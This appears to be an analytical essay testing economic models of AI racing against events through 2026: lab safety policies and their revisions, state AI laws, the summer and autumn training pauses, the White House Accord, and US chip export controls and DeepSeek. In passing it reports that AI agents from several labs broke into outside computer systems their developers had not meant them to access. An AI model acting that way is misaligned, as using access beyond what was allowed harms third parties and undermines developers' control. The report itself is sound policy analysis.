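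A simpler explanation is that companies weaken any promise once it becomes expensive, whether or not they are in a race. This explains the timing of Anthropic's revisions quite well, but their form less well. A company that only wanted to save money could have removed all its promises to delay, but Anthropic removed the promise where rivals could exploit it and kept it where they could not. However, promises about situations that may never arise are easy to keep, and blaming competitors is a convenient excuse.

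In the model, independents, the teams that act safely without any pledge from others, do best when the risk is high. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction: its commitment was close to unconditional in 2023, when it thought its models posed little risk of catastrophe, and became conditional as they grew more dangerous. The difference probably arises because a setback in the model ruins only the team that cut corners, so a team can protect itself by being careful. Anthropic argued that careless rivals could cause a catastrophe however careful it was.

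The spread of the first policy is harder to explain. In a prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should have welcomed Anthropic's promise and made none of their own. Copying makes more sense in a stag hunt, where a believable promise gives rivals a reason to be careful too. But companies gave up little by making promises in 2023, when the dangerous thresholds still seemed some way off and governments were asking for such policies. Anthropic reports that some companies have since built filters against biological weapons similar to its own, which is better evidence of a stag hunt than copied policies are.

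Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are the best example of a lab keeping a costly promise when it faced no legal penalty for breaking it. The company had estimated that the security standard alone would require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or related tasks. It applied the safeguards before it was sure they were necessary, because its policy required it to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise.

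This counts against the basic prisoner's dilemma, in which players break any unenforced promise. Adding a penalty to Anthropic's reputation would make the model fit, since some of its staff and customers presumably chose it for its stance on safety. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the penalty, and a large enough one would explain any promise that a lab keeps. Anthropic also described the burden as reasonable, so the episode provides little evidence about whether a lab would keep a promise as burdensome as a pause.

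### When states made the promises law

The companies' safety policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the AI governance research centre GovAI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar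 on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Incident reports and audits make it more likely that outsiders will notice a breach, and fines make a breach more expensive. But a fine of a million dollars is only 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company New York covers, and it would not slow a lab the way punishment slows a cheat in Han and colleagues' model. Bad publicity from a failed audit might hurt a lab more than the fine.

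None of the three laws sets a danger level at which every lab must pause. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to promise less, since they write the frameworks and can revise them. Anthropic removed its promise to pause less than two months after the California law took effect. The law does not appear to have forced this change, because the company handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework and could have kept the promise in its voluntary policy.

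The models correctly predicted that labs would make burdensome promises depend on their rivals' conduct, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. They also predicted that unenforced promises would fail, but Anthropic kept its promise on safeguards in 2025, when the burden was manageable. Its promise to pause was not tested because, as far as outsiders know, Anthropic withdrew it before having to choose between breaking it and falling behind.

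## The slowdown of 2026: pauses, pledges and the White House Accord

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but by the end of August Anthropic and OpenAI had each stopped some of their training, with no agreement between them. More slowdowns followed in the autumn, and six companies signed a pledge with the US president. That year, economists also published three models of whether competing labs can slow down.

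### From an open letter to a delayed model

In June 2026 Anthropic called for an option to pause AI development. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies petitioned Washington in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The labs use "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of AI abilities so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh counted 1,386 signatures by mid-September. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement within hours (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

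That summer, AI agents from several labs got into outside computer systems that their developers had not meant them to access. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

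OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, judged its new safeguards sufficient and said it would release the model soon. The danger threshold in OpenAI's own policy therefore slowed Astra, but only by weeks, and OpenAI was already rewriting the policy.

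Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents that came to light in late July, but at first it seemed to be taking the opposite course. On 14 August it said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It disclosed the pause about two weeks later. Given these dates, the pause probably overlapped with the supposed standoff.

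In September Amodei proposed a three-step plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, outside evaluators would work inside each lab with the access of an employee. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. By 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI had also endorsed pacing.

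OpenAI stopped another training run on 20 September after a further incident. It then paused all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

In between, on 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the four layers of control that Gan describes, each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies face no penalty for breaking the accord, need not publish their audits, and made no promise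 about how fast they would develop AI.

The last slowdown came on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model. The company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, from November to January. Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to alignment and related work. According to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026), the company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

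| Slowdown | What the lab stopped | For how long | After an incident of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | Yes |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days | Yes |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | No, according to Amodei |

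### Progress during the slowdown

Labs kept releasing new models despite all this. Anthropic announced two versions of its strongest model on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). OpenAI released Astra and then an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra. On 18 November Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026).

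AI models were also improving faster than before. In June the best score on Epoch AI's capability index was about 161. In November Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). That is a gain of 13 points in about five months, compared with about 14 points a year previously. The labs had probably started work on some of these models before the pauses, so any effect of the pauses on abilities may not show until 2027.

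The best evidence about speed inside a lab comes from METR, an independent AI evaluator that had access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

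A six-week delay offsets little of an acceleration that large. A lab that doubles its speed and then stops completely for six weeks of the year still makes 77 percent more progress than it used to. In his September essay, Amodei gave the acceleration as a reason for pacing and wrote that progress would "still seem fast".

### What Gan's model predicts and what it assumes

Gan's model starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A disaster at any lab wipes out what every lab stands to gain.

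Delay makes the labs safer in this model because they learn more about safety before they reach each new level of ability. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, which makes the probability of disaster 1 − e^(−H). Let V be the amount by which H would fall if all the labs took one month longer. Whether a lab accepts that month depends on three quantities:

- r is the monthly discount rate, or what a lab loses by getting its payoff a month later.
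- π is the prize for commercial leadership, as a share of everything the labs stand to gain.
- κ (kappa) is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning that prize.

With N labs, finishing a month sooner is worth r + κ(N − 1)π/N to each. Gan sets N to 3, r to 0.25 percent and π to one half, and obtains 0.075 for κ, so the month is worth 2.75 percent. A lab that waits alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by waiting together. It therefore waits only if V is at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

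Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so none loses its place. A month's delay is then worthwhile if V is only 0.25 percent. The labs therefore take 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of disaster falls from 75 to 6 percent. To achieve this, the rule cuts capabilities research from 50 percent of each lab's computing power to 0.06 percent.

Gan fitted κ to the assumed racing speed, so the model does not predict that speed. If κ is halved, the labs spend 8 percent and take 29 months. If it is doubled, they spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, and take less than 15 months. Nobody has measured κ, so the model cannot predict how fast real labs will go, only how they respond when something changes.

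| Change | Labs' response | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | All spend 50% on capabilities | 75% |
| One lab cuts its research to 0.06% | The other two cut theirs to 35% | 57% |
| Every lab must spend 25% on safety | All raise capability research to 75% | 54% |
| A fourth lab joins | All raise capability research to 95% | 81% |
| A common rule sets the best shared level | All spend 0.06% | 6% |

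One lab's restraint achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would. If the lab slows down only slightly, its rivals may either slow down or speed up. When N labs are roughly level, rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is less. With three labs the threshold is 3, the same ratio Gan assumed.

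Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company can still choose its own speed and gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. The table's third row gives an idea of how much, and accounts for safer labs responding by racing harder. Stafford and colleagues found the same kind of risk compensation in their model of states.

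### Danger that both firms share

In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, two firms race when risk is low and hold back when it is high. Each firm earns profits throughout, with no prize for finishing first. Its profit rate is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's speed can range from 0 to 1, and safety research advances at speed g.

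The outcome depends on what a firm loses by slowing from full speed to g. If its rival also slows down, the firm's profit growth falls by (1 − g)(α − β). If the rival keeps racing, it falls by more, (1 − g)α. In the simplest version of the model, the rate of disaster is constant whenever the leader is ahead of the safety research. Lasting joint restraint is impossible if that rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium if it is above (1 − g)α.

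When α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider an effective disaster rate of 0.9, where racing and pacing are both equilibria. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up and both then race again, the leader earns 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival joins the slowdown instead, both firms do better than by racing, so the problem is one of trust, as in a stag hunt.

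Firms find it harder to trust each other when they cannot see each other's progress. If a firm reveals its models only after a lag L, it can race in secret and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. With g at one half, a six-month lag allows a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Between the two limits, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. Above the upper limit, pacing can last however long the lag is, because the danger alone is enough to deter racing.

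Their July paper, *Racing to Ruin*, assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. When danger is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If the firms cannot immediately see whether the other has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop first. The September model fits the pauses of 2026 better, because all the labs that paused training in the summer or September later resumed.

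Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published their model's predictions in June, before the first pause. Their main prediction, that more firms will mean more speed and less safety, assumes that the industry's total resources stay fixed. In the model, giving each firm more to spend always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can make the race safer when there are few firms, because each can spend more on safety as well as speed.

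They are also more hopeful than Gan about restraint by a single lab. They explain in UChicago Harris that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. The slowdown of 2026 could in principle show which model is more accurate.

### Did restraint spread?

A simple winner-take-all model implies that no lab will stop while a close rival keeps going, so the two labs that did stop are evidence against it. Their pauses are consistent with Gan's model, in which a short delay barely reduces a lab's expected payoff. Finishing six weeks late lowers a lab's chance of the prize from 33 to 31 percent, but it also lowers the danger, so the expected payoff falls by only about a tenth of one percent. In general, a lab in equilibrium has already chosen its best speed and loses little by moving slightly away from it, so only a much longer pause could be evidence against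 Gan's model.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", as Constantin reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). Six weeks is long by the industry's standards, because a model typically stays on top for only about seven. GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2 by mid-November, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Anthropic therefore announced its delay while roughly level with a rival, a situation in which its own policy no longer committed it to delaying.

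There is no sign yet that one lab's restraint made another slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused after incidents of their own, and OpenAI's two-week pause was over by the time it announced it. Anthropic's summer pause looks like a response to OpenAI's only if judged by the dates of their public announcements. Google kept releasing models through the autumn. These events fit Gan's prediction of a weak response better than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' prediction that rivals will follow.

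But their prediction is about credible commitments, and the summer pauses were not commitments. OpenAI's brief pause to repair its security gave competitors no reason to slow down. Anthropic's delay until January is a better test, since rivals learned of it while it was under way and can decide whether to postpone their own training runs. As of 5 December, they had had five days to decide. The test is still imperfect, because Amodei promised to extend the delay only if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its safety and security work, and rivals may expect the delay to end on time.

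The August confusion supports Fudenberg and Koh's point about hidden information. If journalists and safety experts could not tell that Anthropic had paused, its competitors may not have known either. Evaluators inside the labs would help, and Fudenberg and Koh recommend them for this reason. Anthropic has begun working with some, and the accord's signatories agreed to outside auditors. These steps don't count as a successful prediction, because Amodei had proposed such evaluators before Fudenberg and Koh did.

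Their model also leaves out the technical help that openness can give rivals. In the model, a firm that reveals how far it has got gives away nothing about how it got there, but real labs may be unable to reassure a rival without also teaching it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration, saying it could help other developers go faster.

The accord took effect too recently to draw many conclusions from it. The labs kept releasing models after signing it, as Gan's model implies, but this was easy to predict without a model because the pledge doesn't limit the pace of development. Anthropic's delay came two months after the accord, which did not require it. Gan's model makes a more distinctive prediction that labs will race harder as their safety work improves. In August OpenAI did the opposite in the short run, adding safeguards and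 slowing training together. That is what one would expect when a lab suddenly learns that its models are more dangerous than it thought. Gan's calculation instead assumes that the underlying danger stays the same as safety work increases.

The slowdown also did not test the effect of adding labs. No major competitor entered or left the race when the pauses began, so a change in the number of labs cannot explain why OpenAI and Anthropic moved resources towards safety.

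### Why the labs stopped

In all three models, a disaster harms the whole industry, but the incidents of 2026 mainly threatened the lab whose models caused them. A company whose AI breaks into another firm's computers risks lawsuits, lost customers and an investigation, and it may worry that the same model could get into its own systems. It therefore has reason to stop and fix the fault whatever its rivals do. The evolutionary model behind the laboratory race includes this kind of risk, and its teams become safe without any agreement when the risk is high.

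This explains the timing and length of the first three pauses better than shared danger does. Each came after an incident at the lab that paused, and OpenAI resumed once it had fixed the security problem. But an incident was not enough on its own. Axios reported that every major AI lab had disclosed recent security incidents, yet by early September only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed pauses. Other labs may have paused without telling anyone, as Anthropic did at first.

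The November delay is harder to explain this way. Amodei called it a precaution, not a response to an incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had told investors in an amended securities filing (November 2026) that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. That suggests a general fear about where the technology is going, closer to the shared danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

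None of the three models includes employees, who may have had more influence than competitors did. A frontier lab depends on a small number of researchers who can easily find work elsewhere. OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics and its head of safety systems, among others. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. Some people in the industry credited the employees' statement for the pauses. This is uncertain because the incidents helped prompt both the statement and the pauses, and OpenAI would have had to secure its systems even without the statement.

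Politicians were applying pressure too. By 10 August US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Representative Ted Lieu's office. A company might pause to show that it can regulate itself. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI also told the White House in advance that it planned to delay Astra. Fear of legislation is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's delay, because Amodei announced it in an essay that asked Congress for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. He could still have hoped to influence the content of the law.

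Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Race models usually assume that slowing down costs a lab money, and a company about to face investors should be especially reluctant to do it. Yet Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Investors may fear a catastrophic lawsuit more than a late product, or they may have concluded that a company able to wait must be in a strong position. We can't tell which from one price movement, but it suggests that a short delay hurts a lab less than a winner-take-all model implies.

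A shortage of chips might also lead a lab to present a delay as caution. Anthropic had just launched a new model and needed computing power to serve its customers, and it has not published what it did with the machines it would have used for pretraining. This explanation fits OpenAI less well, because securing its systems would not have ended a shortage, and the new safeguards required more computing power. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

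Private danger is probably the main cause of the summer and September pauses, with staff pressure making it easier for managers to act. None of the explanations fits the November delay as well, and several could be true at once.

### Who benefits from a slowdown

Some critics think that pacing serves the labs that propose it. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Amodei's own case for pacing partly fits this criticism. He argued in September that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a leading company would want. The accord's signatories will also meet regularly to set standards, and Gan reports that the law firm Crowell & Moring has noted this may raise antitrust concerns.

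One reply is that a rule can serve a selfish firm and the public at once, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' argument for common rules implies. But their argument does not help an outsider tell a useful rule from one that only protects the firm.

The details of a rule are a better guide to its effect on competition than its supporters' motives. A limit on how fast the most advanced models can improve would mainly constrain the leaders and let followers catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while its rival races to draw level, which erodes the incumbent's lead instead of protecting it. Expensive audits and risk assessments, by contrast, burden small companies more unless the law exempts them. Amodei's outline for legislation includes both kinds of rule, so its effect on competition would depend on which companies Congress covered.

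Amodei also replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The delayed release of Claude in 2022 supports this claim, though the sacrifice was smaller than it looks in hindsight. The November delay is a weaker example because Anthropic's share price rose.

Other critics complain that the labs have done too little. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions by each company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive about the company's pause. To her, pacing means that labs give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. It does not require a delay of any fixed length. Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then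 build powerful AI first.

He also says that some useful forms of coordination between labs are legally difficult and need the government's support. If so, the accord may leave out speed because of competition law rather than because the companies were unwilling to slow down together. Gan's model would predict the same omission from the labs' incentives alone. A legal exemption for agreements on pace would help separate the two explanations, since competition law could not explain why companies still refused to make one.

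The prediction that close rivals never pause alone was wrong. The prediction that one lab's restraint will do little to slow the others has been right so far, but only over a few months and with pauses too short for rivals to need to respond much. Gan's forecast that the accord would not slow the race also looks right, though a baseline of "no change" did equally well. The claim that high shared danger ends racing remains untested because nobody has measured the danger. The claim that having more labs shifts resources towards speed also remains untested, because the number of leading labs did not change when the pauses began.

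## Chip controls and DeepSeek: the United States and China as racing states

No Chinese company signed the White House Accord, so the accord did not change the rivalry between the United States and China. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager built their formal model for rivals of this kind. They published it before January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that persuaded many Americans that China was closer than they had thought. The release is therefore new evidence on the paper's main question, whether states become more or less careful when they learn how large the gap between them is.

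### When knowing the gap makes a race safer

Each state in the model trades off performance against safety, and the parameter m sets how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which the states know neither state's capability, only their own, or both states'.

If the race is fully decisive, the leader sets its safety using the formulas from the 2013 model. With enmity at 0.9, a leader with a capability of 1.2 makes these choices.

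| What the leader knows | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own capability, 1.2 | 0.63 | 37% |
| Its rival is close, at 1.1 | 0.11 | 89% |
| Its rival is far behind, at 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

A rival at 1.1 could overtake the leader by cutting a few precautions, so the leader cuts its own to stay ahead. A rival at 0.2 would have to drop every precaution just to draw level, which would make disaster certain if it won.

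When luck matters more, cutting corners does less to help a state win. Two states that know they are equally capable each set their safety at 2/(mη), again capped at 1. With enmity (η) at 0.9, that is 0.22 if m is 10, 0.56 if m is 4, and full safety if m is 2. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot the average risk over all possible capability gaps for the same enmity. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer when m is lower. States that know nobody's capability are never at more risk than states that know only their own.

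Two Cold War examples illustrate the mechanism. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961, when US officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would have made that race less urgent. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 made the space race more urgent because it revealed a close rival. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority, but now pushed an American satellite project forward. Its first launch attempt failed that December.

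### What a lead is worth

A state in this model cannot change its rival's capability, so it cannot impose export controls. But the model's payoffs show how much a leader would gain by holding its rival back. In a fully decisive race with public information, the leader's expected payoff is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to 1. With enmity at 0.9, that payoff is 0.11 at a gap of 0.1, 0.56 at a gap of 0.5, and 1 at a gap of 0.9 or more.

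A leader should therefore refuse to sell anything that would shrink a narrow lead. If its lead is larger than it needs, it can safely sell older technology. American chip sales are evidence against the model only if the United States had a lead no larger than it needed.

The follower's payoff also rises with the gap, because a secure leader is more careful and a disaster would harm both sides. So chips that help a follower catch up without overtaking can leave it worse off. This effect is small when enmity is high, and a real government is unlikely to turn down chips for that reason.

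### American chip policy since 2022

Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. These are the main US decisions on their sale to China.

| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Restricted chips that Nvidia had redesigned to stay within the 2022 limits | Tighter |
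| December 2024 | Restricted the fast memory that AI chips need, and more tools | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Required licences for Nvidia's H20, which stopped its sale | Tighter |
| July and August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Opened the way to sales of the stronger H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries | Tighter |

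The table leaves out worldwide limits that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration withdrew in May.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with much less processing power than its best chips. The H200 has about 6.7 times the H20's processing power. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced a presumption against selling such chips with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sellers must show that exports won't delay American orders, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. Shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half the number its maker sells for use in the United States. The government also takes a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra.

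The limit on volume fits a state that wants to stay ahead but does not need to maximise its lead. The bureau wrote that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, out of more than 3.4 million that the companies had asked to sell (Huamani and Rugaber 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). If all were H200s, they would have the processing power of nearly six million H20s. The buyers included Alibaba (75,000 chips) and Tencent (150,000), although the Pentagon has linked both companies to the Chinese military. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia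 H200 Exports to China*.

An approval is not a delivery. Nvidia called its shipments limited, and in November it stopped them even though it had licences.

Officials defended the sales as a way to win the race. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". Kessler said in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security that H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". On this argument, the United States gives up part of its lead now so that Chinese chipmakers lose customers and fall further behind later.

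That argument works only if American chips replace Chinese ones. Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). If Huawei can sell everything it makes, each imported chip adds to China's total without reducing Huawei's sales. The argument is stronger in the long run, because Huawei would have less reason to expand if its customers expected to keep buying from Nvidia.

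The United States could also have sold chips in exchange for Chinese restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. But the published conditions on H200 sales concern supply, security and the identity of users, and none requires China to hold back its AI development.

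### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. o1 was then the best-known model that reasons at length before answering, and OpenAI had released its first version only four months earlier. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's underlying model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and chip purchases. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

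The previous May, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had put the American lead at two or three years. The investor Marc Andreessen now called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei doubted that the gap had shrunk. He argued that DeepSeek's underlying model performed close to the level of American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost was in line with the usual fall in prices. He wanted stricter chip controls. DeepSeek had trained on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 limits and could not sell to China after October 2023, so the model's success showed little about how well the later limits worked.

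The release changed what Americans believed about China much faster than it could have changed China's abilities, so it comes close to the change in information that the model describes. If the United States saw the race as decisive, the model predicts that it would have reduced its precautions.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Link to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 21 January | Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety and announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres | None: both came before the shock |
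| Late January | Altman promised to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward | Direct |
| 29 January | Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off AI trade and research with China | Direct |
| February | Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future | Possible |
| February | House members introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices | Direct |
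| March | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety document | None known |
| April | The government restricted the H20 | Plausible |
| April | Testers said OpenAI had cut their time from months to days | They named only American rivals |
| May | Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model for the first time | None known, and in the opposite direction |

OpenAI, at least, sped up. Altman wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor". Within days the company released o3-mini, its first reasoning model available to free users, though it had announced the model in December.

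The evidence on precautions is much weaker. The revoked order and Stargate cannot be responses to the market shock, though they look the most like a national shift from safety to speed. OpenAI's shorter testing fits the model's prediction, but insiders blamed American rivals for it. Anthropic was following its own policy.

DeepSeek pushed OpenAI towards releasing a model that anyone could download, but OpenAI then delayed that model in the summer to run more safety tests. A company can therefore respond to a rival by copying its product and still be careful about how it does so.

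Legislators and officials mostly tried to hold China back by restricting chips, trade and the use of DeepSeek's products. The model leaves out this response because its states can defend a narrow lead only by cutting their own safety. If a government can also slow its rival, it need not take fewer precautions when the gap shrinks. Export controls might then have protected safety at home, though nobody has shown that any American lab tested for longer because of them.

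### How far behind China is

The size of the gap between the United States and China depends on whether one measures models or computing power. On Epoch AI's index in June 2026, OpenAI's best model was about 8 points ahead of Alibaba's, or roughly seven months of progress at the earlier rate. That lead is narrow, given that the United States is selling H200 chips to China.

The gap in computing power is much wider. In its November analysis, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's best chips also use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work, though China has plenty of electricity. Two sites are not enough to measure the gap between the countries, but Epoch AI had earlier estimated, in 2025, that the United States had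 about 75 percent of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China had 15 percent.

These figures also understate what Chinese companies can use, because the companies rent chips abroad. The November 2026 rule addresses this by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Smuggling adds an unknown number of chips. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) describes senators pressing Nvidia's chief executive on how many chips may have reached China.

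An official who thinks computing power will decide the race could therefore see the American lead as comfortable and the H200 sales as harmless. An official who compares the two countries' AI models would see a lead of months and refuse the sales. The formal model represents capability as a single number, so it cannot distinguish the two positions.

### What China has done

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Chinese government has tried to solve that problem at home, and in May 2024 it set up a third national semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). By December 2026, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December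 2026). Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so this does not show that DeepSeek can do without Nvidia's chips.

Any race model would imply that a follower that cannot buy chips should build them. It is harder for these models to explain why China has discouraged its companies from buying chips that the United States allowed them to buy. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to license the H20, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible security flaws in the chip. They later told companies to avoid another Nvidia chip. In December 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said China was "rejecting" the H200 too, as Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

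A state that expected the race to end within two or three years would presumably take every chip it could get, but one planning for a longer contest might give up some computing power to guarantee customers for Huawei. China may also have feared that Washington would cut off the supply again, and it had good reason to, given Washington's record since 2022.

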